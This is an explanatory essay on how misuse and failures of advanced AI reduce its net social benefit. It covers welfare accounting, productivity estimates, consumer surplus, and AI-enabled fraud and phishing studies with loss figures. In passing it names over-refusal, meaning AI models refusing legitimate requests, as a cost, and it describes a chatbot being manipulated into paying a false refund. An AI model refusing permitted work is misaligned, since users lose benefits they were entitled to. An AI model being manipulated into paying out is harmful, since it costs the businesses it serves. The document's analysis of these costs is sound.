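# How Misuse and Failures of Advanced AI Reduce Its Net Social Benefit

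## What is the net social benefit of AI, and how can misuse and failure reduce it?

The net social benefit of artificial intelligence (AI) is the gains to everyone it affects minus the losses, including losses to people who have never used it. Advanced AI systems can write text and computer code, make images and speech, and analyse data. Some, known as AI agents, also take actions such as running programs or making purchases with little supervision of each step. People use these systems in medicine, scientific research, education and business. Criminals use them too, and the systems make mistakes that lose people money, waste their time and sometimes harm their health.

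The idea of net social benefit comes from welfare economics, and governments use it to decide whether a road or a regulation is worth having. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for such decisions, defines social value as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, including income, health, security and the environment. British officials normally count only effects on UK residents. That boundary is too narrow for AI, because a model built in one country can help a fraudster in another steal from someone in a third.

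An AI company's profit is a much narrower measure because it counts only the firm's own revenue and costs. It leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, and any harm to third parties that the firm never has to pay for. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces, is also misleading. A free chatbot that saves someone an afternoon may add nothing to GDP, while spending on security software raises it even if the software only restores the safety people had before the threat appeared. Crime can also add to GDP, and *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an illegal online pharmacy that rents web hosting from a legitimate company and so contributes to the gross product of that company's country. The UK government tells its analysts to leave GDP out when they compare options, partly because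 most projects are too small to affect it.

### The basic terms

Every figure in a calculation of net benefit is a difference between the world with the AI system and the world that would have existed without it, which economists call the counterfactual. If an AI tool cuts a one-hour task to 40 minutes, but ordinary software would have cut it to 45, the AI has saved five minutes.

We should likewise count only AI's marginal harm, which is the harm it adds beyond what would have happened with other available tools. If a gang sends 1,000 scam emails with AI and would have sent 900 equally convincing ones by hand, AI is responsible for the damage done by the extra 100. Anderson and colleagues faced this problem with the internet. They separated old crimes that had moved online, such as tax fraud, from crimes whose methods had changed, such as card fraud, and from crimes that could not exist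 without the internet. The distinction matters because the follow-up study *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* found that about half of all property crime now happens online, and some of that crime would have happened without the internet.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. If a fraudster uses a voice-cloning app to imitate a man's daughter and empty his savings account, the man's loss is an externality of the company's decision to sell the app. Prices do not reflect such losses, so products that cause them are too cheap and people use them too much. Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay £30 a month for a chatbot but pays £20 has a surplus of £10 a month.

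Many of the losses are uncertain, and analysts often count them at their expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A system with a 1% chance each year of a failure costing £50 million, and no other risk, has an expected loss of £500,000 a year. The UK government warns that the usual ranges around a central estimate often miss tail risks, which are rare but extreme losses. Missing them matters when judging whether frequent accidents or one catastrophe could outweigh AI's gains, a question that a later section examines using four scenarios.

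Counting deaths in the same sum as money also requires a monetary value for preventing them, since leaving it out would in effect value safety at zero. The value of a statistical life is the amount that policymakers treat as worth spending to prevent one expected death. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for each of a million people. It prevents ten expected deaths, and at an illustrative £2 million each it is worth £20 million. British officials call their version the value of a prevented fatality, and they stress that it prices a small change in risk, not anyone's life.

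### Three groups of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the assessment.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. It includes scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, the manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are cases in which a system fails, or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. They range from invented facts and faulty code to a possible future loss of human control over AI. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI across society and the economy, even when each system works as intended; the main examples are lost jobs and people's growing dependence on machines for their judgments. (The European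 Union's AI Act uses the same phrase differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

The discussion below focuses on malicious use ("misuse") and malfunctions ("failure"), and covers systemic effects only where they change the size of the gains or losses. Bengio and colleagues note that these categories overlap and leave some risks out. Their 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, so it omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. Because the categories overlap, the same loss can involve both misuse and failure. If a fraudster talks a customer-service chatbot into paying a false refund, the fraudster has misused the chatbot and the chatbot has also failed. The loss should be counted only once, under either heading.

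### The ledger

With these terms, net benefit comes down to one line of arithmetic:

Net benefit = gains from intended use − misuse losses − failure losses − spending on safeguards and defence − forgone benefits

The gains include time saved, better health, higher output and consumer surplus. Losses from misuse and failure include both the immediate damage and the cost of repairing it. Safeguards and defence include work by AI developers, such as testing a model before release, and by everyone else, such as a bank's extra identity checks.

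Forgone benefits are gains that people lose because someone restricted, delayed or distrusted AI, or because a model refused a legitimate request that resembled a harmful one (over-refusal). They are easy to overlook because no one is billed for them. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Anderson and colleagues described the same effect in online banking, where customers' loss of trust left banks paying for branch staff and cheque clearing that they might otherwise have cut. Defences can also make people lose benefits, as when a spam filter hides an important message.

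A technology can increase losses and still benefit society overall. Anderson and colleagues argued that even if the internet raised the total cost of crime, its productivity gains could still leave society much better off. They also showed that defence can cost far more than criminals earn. The botnet (a network of hijacked computers) behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. Even a third of that spending is more than 100 times what the owners earned. Extra spending on defence is worthwhile only if it reduces losses by at least the amount spent plus the value of any benefits it blocks.

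### Stolen money and double counting

Losses from theft are easy to count twice. Suppose a thief takes £1,000 from a customer and an insurer repays it. Adding the customer's £1,000 to the insurer's £1,000 gives £2,000, but only £1,000 was stolen, and the payout moves that loss from the customer to the insurer. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves payouts out of its estimates for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. It includes the cost of running the insurance, because the staff and offices that handle claims could have been used for something else.

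The ledger here follows UK government practice and includes even the first £1,000, although the case for counting it is less obvious. Economists call a payment for which nobody receives goods or services in return a transfer. The payer loses exactly what the recipient gains, so society as a whole is no richer or poorer. On a strict reading, theft is also a transfer, and its only social costs are distress, lost working time, police work, locks and alarms. The government considers that reading a poor guide to policy because it understates the value of preventing fraud. It tells officials either to treat the proceeds as a one-sided transfer, as if the money had left the country, or to enter them as a cost. Both methods count the victim's full loss and ignore the thief's gain.

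*Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) estimates that fraud against individuals in England and Wales, whether or not it involved AI, cost £9.2 billion in the year to March 2024. Stolen money made up £3.2 billion of that. Emotional harm accounted for £1.9 billion, lost output £1.1 billion and health care £0.9 billion, and most of the rest was spending by banks, police and courts. So about two-thirds of the cost would remain even if stolen money counted as a pure transfer.

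Forgone benefits can also cause double counting. An analyst should subtract them only from potential gains, meaning what AI would bring if nobody restricted or distrusted it. A survey of the time people actually saved already excludes the time they could have saved but did not, so an analyst who starts from such a survey should not subtract that time again.

### A worked example

A hypothetical bank introduces an AI assistant to handle payments and account queries. All the figures are invented, and each compares the assistant with the call centre it replaces.

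Customers make 11 million requests a year that the assistant could usefully handle. Each one it handles saves the bank and the customer £3 between them, so the potential gain is £33 million. The assistant wrongly refuses some requests, and some customers telephone instead because they do not trust it. Together these account for 1 million requests and £3 million of lost benefit. Of the 10 million requests the assistant handles, 1% go wrong, at an average cost of £100. One in 10,000 leads to a fraud that would not otherwise have happened, at a cost of £5,000, of which £3,000 is stolen money and £2,000 is distress, lost work and investigation. The bank also spends £8 million a year on monitoring and identity checks.

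| £ million a year | Starting case | Error rate rises to 2% | Fraud rate rises to 4 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential gains from intended use | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Misuse losses | −5 | −5 | −20 |
| Failure losses | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Safeguards and defence | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Forgone benefits | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Net benefit** | **7** | **−3** | **−8** |

The assistant starts with a net benefit of £7 million a year. If the error rate doubles, the total turns negative, although the assistant still gets 98 requests in 100 right. In the last column, frauds are still very rare, at one request in 2,500, but they do even more damage because each one costs so much. With everything else unchanged, the total reaches zero at an error rate of 1.7%, or at a fraud rate of 2.4 in 10,000. The UK government calls such thresholds switching values and requires its analysts to calculate them for the option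 they prefer.

Whether AI has a net benefit can depend on whether stolen money counts as a social loss. In the last column, thieves take £12 million of the £20 million in misuse losses. An analyst who treated that £12 million as a transfer rather than a loss would report a net benefit of £4 million instead of a net loss of £8 million. In real cases, analysts must also estimate every number in the table. A later section examines how they do this and how reliable the results are.

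### Who gains and who loses

The total also doesn't show how the bank and its customers fare separately. Suppose that, of the £30 million the assistant actually saves, £18 million is the bank's staff costs and £12 million is customers' time. The bank pays for the safeguards and bears £2 million of the cost of errors and £1 million of the cost of fraud. Customers bear the other £8 million from errors and £4 million from fraud. In the starting case, the bank then receives the entire £7 million net benefit, and customers as a group neither gain nor lose. Most customers save a little time, but 1,000 fraud victims lose an average of £4,000 each.

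If errors double and the bank and its customers share the cost in the same proportions, the bank still makes £5 million a year and customers lose £8 million. The service now does more harm than good, but the bank still profits and so has no financial reason to stop.

Adding up pounds also treats a pound lost by a poor household as equal to a pound gained by a rich one. British officials may correct for this by weighting each group's gains and losses. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. A group on half the national median has a weight of about 2.5, so a loss of £100 counts as roughly £250. Officials must also show the unweighted figures.

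Economists disagree about how far benefit-cost analysis should go beyond measuring efficiency. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, describes it as mainly a test of efficiency. He favours separate estimates for each group of interest, so that decision-makers can see both the total and its distribution. The US government revised its guidance on regulatory analysis in 2023, but a new administration later withdrew the revision and restored the 2003 version. The economist Kenkel, who commented on the 2023 draft, expects the choice between measuring efficiency alone and measuring social welfare more broadly to remain a central dispute.

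## How large are the gains, and can output rise while people end up worse off?

The most direct way to find out what AI is worth to its users is to ask how much money they would want to give it up. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said whether they would accept it to go without all such tools for a month. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under that curve is the average amount users would need to give up the tools for a month.

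That average was $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users aged 18 to 64, it comes to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Collis and Brynjolfsson's figure for 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The newest estimate, from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the value per user had fallen slightly. US output is about $34 trillion a year, so $183 billion is a little over half of 1% of it.

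A minority of users accounts for much of this value. Half of users said they would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% said they would refuse even $500. If each person in that 12% values access at exactly $500, the group contributes $60 of the $124.50 average. Their true valuations could be far higher, which is one reason Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the total may be too low. It may also be too high, because nobody in the survey lost access or received any money, and people often want more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it.

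The total is also a gross gain, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out externalities such as fraud victims' losses. Nearly half of the people they surveyed use AI at work, where some of the time they save may also raise their employer's output. If so, adding the consumer surplus to the productivity estimates below would count part of the gain twice.

### What the data centre boom adds to GDP

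US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, estimated how much larger this spending has made the American economy. He used a Federal Reserve model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

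Spending above that trend reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, mostly computers, which don't add to American GDP. Subtracting them leaves roughly 0.3% of GDP. The model also accounts for extra demand raising interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing. After both adjustments, GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would have been. Share prices have also risen, which leads people to spend more because they feel richer. Including that effect, the gain was about 0.6%.

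A year earlier, Furman had produced a much more striking number. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* that, by Furman's calculation, US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without data centres and information-processing technology. Furman removed one kind of spending from the growth figures and left everything else unchanged. The newer estimate includes a counterfactual in which imports and interest rates would also have been lower, so it is the better guide to what the boom has added. It could still be too low. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses to any change, partly because its equations are based on data from calm periods.

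Neither number measures the gains from AI, however. Data centres are part of the cost of providing AI, and they benefit people only through the services they supply. Furman excludes any resulting rise in productivity, and describes the signs of one so far as "debatable and not large".

### How Acemoglu arrives at 0.66%

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates how much AI will add to productivity over ten years. He uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that when one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by roughly that part's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage cut in its costs. If haircuts made up 1% of the economy and became 10% cheaper to provide, productivity would rise by about 0.1%.

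Acemoglu therefore needs to estimate the share of tasks AI will affect and the saving on those tasks. For the share, he draws on earlier studies to estimate that language models and computer vision could do or help with nearly 20% of the tasks in the US economy. He expects only 23% of those to be worth using AI for within ten years, because for the rest, installing the technology would cost more than it saved. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.

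In a handful of workplace experiments, AI cut the labour cost of a task by a little under 30% on average. Labour makes up roughly half of the total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4%. A later section examines this kind of evidence.

4.6% of the economy × 14.4% saving = 0.66%

Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, would thus be at most 0.66% higher after ten years. GDP would rise by more, about 1.1% on the central estimate Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI*. Acemoglu then lowers the productivity figure to 0.53%, because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear link between action and result and an easy way to measure success. He expects AI to save less on harder tasks, such as working out why a patient has had a cough for weeks.

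The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are old. The experiments tested chatbots and coding assistants from 2023 or earlier, and the 23% depends on what AI cost to install and run at the time. Costs have since dropped quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year, and evidence that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The first row is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations.

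| Tasks AI could affect | Share of those worth doing | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 5.0% |

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes, so the bottom row is the roughest. Acemoglu writes that his estimate could change considerably only if AI affected a larger fraction of tasks or made discoveries, such as new drugs and materials. His formula has no term for discoveries. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research. Their examples include AlphaFold, which scientists use to study proteins, and coding tools that accelerate AI research.

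### Higher estimates, and the data so far

Other forecasters expect much more. Walsh mentions a Goldman Sachs prediction that AI will raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. Furman told a seminar in July 2026 that he expected annual growth in US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 冯's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. After a decade, the extra percentage point a year would leave output per hour about 10% higher than it would otherwise be, which is about 15 times Acemoglu's figure. The comparison is loose, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment. Furman also thought AI might already have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. If so, most of the gain Acemoglu allowed for a whole decade may have arrived already.

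*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) works backwards from what companies spend. The five largest US technology firms put $380 billion into capital projects in 2025, and they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Spending that much makes sense only if a very large improvement is a real possibility. In the paper's model, a boom has to multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7 to explain the investment projected up to 2027. This is evidence of what executives and investors expect, and they have been wrong about new technologies before.

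Economists disagree about whether AI's productivity gains have begun to appear in national statistics. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of them in data revised upwards in early 2026. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that total factor productivity did not drive growth in 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculation it has fallen in 2026. Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effect small so far and attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that a small set of industries accounts for most of the national gain and AI use explains little of the shift.

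The way companies use AI may explain why the effect is so hard to see. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI, though many use it very little. Furman guesses that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large gains, while most have yet to apply AI on any scale and some have become less productive because they are paying staff to experiment with it. If that is right, 0.66% looks too low as a ten-year ceiling, since the other 90% could improve a good deal without better models. But the national data don't yet confirm a gain close to 10%.

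### How GDP can rise while welfare falls

All of these estimates assume that what people produce with AI is worth having. Acemoglu drops this assumption in a second calculation. He argues that some of the new tasks AI creates may have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Such work earns revenue and so adds to GDP, even if the people it targets would be better off without it. He supposes that tasks of this kind raise measured GDP by 2%. To convert that into a change in welfare, he takes the amount of harm per dollar of apparent value from research on social media.

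Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, whose choices could have real financial consequences. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Active users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a product is the usual way to measure consumer surplus, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues did the same for AI.

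The researchers then described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the university if two-thirds of students there signed up. They asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for that to happen. On average, users switched from needing payment to being willing to pay $24 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something. When asked why they used a platform they wished did not exist, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

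The two questions compare using the platform with different alternatives:

Individual surplus = value of using it − value of staying off while others use it

Market surplus = value of using it − value of a world without it

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to quit while everyone else stayed on, but would pay $24 to have everyone quit, themselves included. The $79 difference measures the average user's loss from being left out while others stay on. The paper calls this a product market trap, because each person has a good reason to keep using something that makes many of them worse off. People who don't use the platform suffer too. With them included, the average student would have paid $43 to switch off TikTok.

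Acemoglu's figure follows from the ratio between the two surpluses. Averaging the two platforms gives an individual surplus of $51 and a market surplus of −$15, so each dollar of apparent value goes with a loss of 29 cents. Acemoglu worked from an earlier draft, and his result implies a loss of 36 cents:

2% of GDP × −0.36 = −0.72%

With the revised survey figures, the same method gives about −0.6%. Either way, GDP goes up and welfare goes down.

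Acemoglu does not combine this loss with the gain from his first calculation, but we can if we treat the 0.66% rise in productivity as a rough measure of the rise in welfare. Measured GDP would then be about 3% higher after ten years, while people would be 0.06% worse off, or 0.07% better off with the revised survey figures. Both results are too close to zero to establish whether people would gain or lose, but in either case a 3% rise in GDP could leave people about where they started.

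### Is AI like social media?

The argument's weakest assumption is that AI resembles TikTok. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that people make pictures and songs with AI because it is fun, and that nobody has to use an image generator just because their friends do. He also complained that Acemoglu focuses mostly on bad new products without offering evidence that most new products would be bad.

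The social media research supports part of this objection. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their experiment with map and navigation apps, which people mostly use for their own purposes. The market surplus was smaller than the individual surplus but still large and positive. Most people seem to use chatbots more like maps than like TikTok. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 83% used AI to look for information, 55% for practical guidance and 54% for writing.

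Some uses of AI can leave people worse off even though each of them has a reason to keep using it. Suppose that 100 people apply for one job, and AI makes any cover letter more persuasive. The first applicant to use it gains an advantage. Once all 100 use it, nobody has an advantage and the employer learns less about each applicant, but anyone who stopped alone would fall behind. Every applicant might then say that AI is worth $50 a month to them and still prefer that no applicant had it.

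The $183 billion estimate does not show how common such cases are, because it comes from asking people about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. The same kind of question produced a positive value of $55 for TikTok. Asking the same users about switching off AI for their whole workplace or university would be a much better test. The TikTok result is also limited because the participants were all students, and people who dislike social media may have been more willing to join. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

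The size of the gains supports Cowen's other complaint, that the good new products are missing. Acemoglu projects a welfare loss over a full decade of 0.72% of GDP, which is about $240 billion a year at the current size of the US economy. Less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT, consumer surplus from AI tools has already reached three-quarters of that, or $180 billion. Even if half of this surplus reflected a trap or inflated survey answers, the remaining $90 billion would offset more than a third of the loss. The 0.72% is therefore best read as an illustration of how GDP can mislead. It is too pessimistic as a forecast of AI's overall effect because it includes the bad new tasks but not the good ones.

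Broader research on AI and well-being doesn't settle the matter. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 768 studies of well-being published through 2024. Of these, 44% were positive about AI's effects and 46% were negative. Studies of income and health were mostly positive, while those of inequality and social cohesion were mostly negative, which is consistent with the possibility that people could become richer but lose in other ways. But more than half of the studies were conceptual and contained no data, so the counts reflect what researchers expect and don't measure how large any of the effects are.

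### Songs that hardly anyone plays

Some activity adds to GDP but brings little benefit, even though it manipulates nobody. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, and up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% are fraudulent now, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks accounts for 0.15–0.45% of all plays on the service.

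Streaming companies typically divide royalties according to how often each track is played. A fraudster can therefore collect royalties by uploading thousands of songs and using software to play them repeatedly. That money comes out of what other musicians would have earned. Deezer pays no royalties on the fake plays it detects, but by then the fraudster has already paid for music generators and computing power. Deezer has also paid to store the tracks and to build a detection tool, which it now licenses to other companies. Much of this spending can count as output, though listeners get almost nothing from it.

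The listening figures probably understate the value of AI music. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so fewer people hear them. It also sells a remedy, which gives it a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. The songs can be convincing. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell two AI songs from a human one. Deezer's figures also leave out songs that people make but never upload, such as one for a friend's birthday.

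## How much do AI-enabled fraud and impersonation cost?

A scammer, unlike someone who fakes music streams, has to deceive the victim personally, sometimes after weeks of winning their trust. That used to take a lot of work for each victim, but AI can now do much of it.

### What AI makes cheaper

Fraudsters have long had to choose between sending one vague message to a million people for almost nothing and researching one person to write something that person would believe. A language model can research and write to each of the million separately, including in languages the fraudster doesn't speak. *Global State of Scams 2025* (Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025) surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 countries and territories, and 27% said they check whether an offer is genuine by looking for spelling and grammar mistakes, which AI-written messages rarely contain.

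The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes other uses of AI in fraud. Criminals clone an executive's voice to request a bank transfer, or a grandchild's voice to beg for help in an invented emergency. They make fake videos of celebrities recommending investments. Image generators can also produce false invoices and identity documents to support these stories.

AI's ability to hold long conversations with victims may matter more than any of these. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Chatbots can hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, which removes one of the main limits on how many victims a gang can handle. Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. Calls from a supposed relative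 in distress, perhaps the best-known AI scam, accounted for just over $5 million.

### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Phishing messages impersonate someone trustworthy to get people to click a link or hand over a password. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested such messages on 7,741 university employees as part of the university's security training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address and found information on 4,010 of them. Small, freely available language models then turned the search results for each person into a profile and wrote an email to match.

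Most of those 4,010 people received a personalised AI email. A researcher wrote the emails to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received one of two generic messages. The university let all the emails through its spam filter. The link led to a page explaining the exercise.

| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
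| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

The hand-written emails worked best but cost far more. Each AI email cost about $0.03, or $0.30 per click. Assuming, for illustration, that the researcher's time is worth $20 an hour, each click on a hand-written email cost about $9.60, or 32 times as much.

The advantage of personalised emails over generic phishing may be smaller than the table suggests. All the personalised emails went to people with some information about them online, while 86% of the generic ones went to people with none, whose accounts may more often have been inactive. Among the few hundred people with an online profile who got a generic email, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the message and the length of the profile. But the employees had just been warned to expect phishing.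 *AI Goes Phishing*, published by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, argues that criminals with better models and less wary targets would do better.

A smaller experiment produced much higher click rates. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. The rate was 54% for both emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had adjusted. A year earlier, in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the rate was only 30–44% for AI emails and 69–79% for emails that people designed using a set of psychological rules.

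The two recent experiments compared AI with different kinds of human-written email, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether AI can match a human expert. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for a group of about 25 people, while Czybik and colleagues' researcher wrote a separate email to each person. AI appears to match a good email aimed at a small group, but the small models Czybik and colleagues used did much worse than a person writing to each recipient individually. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

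### Three loss figures for 2025

These experiments can't show how much money people lose, because a click doesn't always lead to a theft. Three widely quoted figures each measure something other than these losses, though they appear to measure them.

| Source | Method | All losses | Losses involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints from the public | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Gallup | Survey of US adults | $68 billion | About $8 billion, if AI scams cost the average amount |
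| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | Online survey in 42 countries and territories | $442 billion | Not measured |

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 were labeled "AI related". The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, so the count misses victims who never suspected that a voice was synthetic. It can also include frauds committed without AI, since someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading program" may mention AI in the complaint.

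The FBI reports that investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, compared with $632 million in complaints that mention AI. It concludes from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because many of those scams may not have used AI.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 adults from a randomly recruited panel, so it did not depend on victims coming forward. In the survey, 5.8% said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, and their average loss was $4,371.

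5.8% × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 = about $68 billion

A few large losses greatly raise that average. Half of the scams people described cost $500 or less, and the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The total may be too low, because Gallup asked only about each household's most expensive scam. Banks, technology companies and the fraud-detection firm Feedzai helped fund the survey, but Gallup has published the questions and the calculation.

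Gallup also collected details of 472 scams, including some against other members of a respondent's household. In 12% of them, people said the scam involved AI or a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake video, image or voice. If those scams cost as much on average as the others:

12% × $68 billion = about $8 billion

This estimate is roughly nine times the FBI's $893 million. The confidence interval for total losses alone puts it between $4 billion and $14 billion. AI scams may also cost victims more than the average scam. The FBI's AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000 in losses, nearly twice the average for all complaints, largely because a larger share of them involved investments. If AI scams in Gallup's survey also cost nearly twice the average, the estimate would rise to about $16 billion.

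### Why the FBI and Gallup figures differ

Gallup's estimate of AI-enabled losses is about nine times the FBI's because its estimate of all losses is 3.3 times as large and its AI share is 2.8 times as large (12% of scams, compared with 4.3% of the money reported to the FBI).

Under-reporting explains much of the first part. Victims reported only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which recorded $16 billion in losses in 2025. They reported 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more but 3% of those under $125, so official figures include a larger share of the money lost than of the scams. The true gap is probably wider than 3.3, since the FBI's total includes losses by businesses and Gallup's doesn't.

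The second part probably arises because Gallup asked about AI directly, while the FBI relies on people to mention it. Neither method can detect AI that the victim didn't notice, and victims may also blame AI for a scam that a skilled person carried out without it.

A similar estimate from the Consumer Federation of America may add little independent support for Gallup's $8 billion. The federation puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion and all online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation appears to have scaled up the FBI's data to account for under-reporting. If so, its AI figure has the same weaknesses as the FBI's label. The federation's AI figure is close to Gallup's partly by chance, because its total is more than twice as large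 and its AI share is much smaller.

### The $442 billion is for all scams

The figure of $442 billion for losses to scams in 42 countries includes scams that did not use AI. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance asked people about 12 kinds of scam, including shopping, investment and romance scams, and then how much they had lost to scams in total. The Russian business daily Ведомости (*Bloomberg*, 2026), citing the news agency Bloomberg, wrongly attributed the whole sum to fraudsters using AI. Interpol's 2026 assessment gives the same sum for financial fraud in general, according to *Financial Fraud Costs the Global Economy Billions in 2025* (Roya News, 2026).

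There is no good reason to assume that Gallup's 12%, an American figure, holds in Kenya or Japan, so applying it to the $442 billion, which would give about $53 billion, is unreliable. Some of the $442 billion was also lost in 2024, because the survey came out in October 2025 and covered the previous 12 months.

Even as a total for all scams, the number is unreliable. The Alliance's previous estimate was $1.03 trillion, according to European Business Magazine's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report* (2024), and fraud is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a year. *Measuring What Matters* explains that the Alliance now uses stricter rules, asking people to confirm large losses and removing answers that contradict each other. In the 2026 survey, 9% of adults said they had lost money, compared with 23% the year before, as the Alliance notes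 alongside *Scams Surge Across the U.S* (2026).

The new method still extrapolates from few people. In France, 129 of 2,410 respondents had lost an average of €1,573 each, and the Alliance scaled this up to a national loss of about €4.6 billion.

### How much would people have lost without AI?

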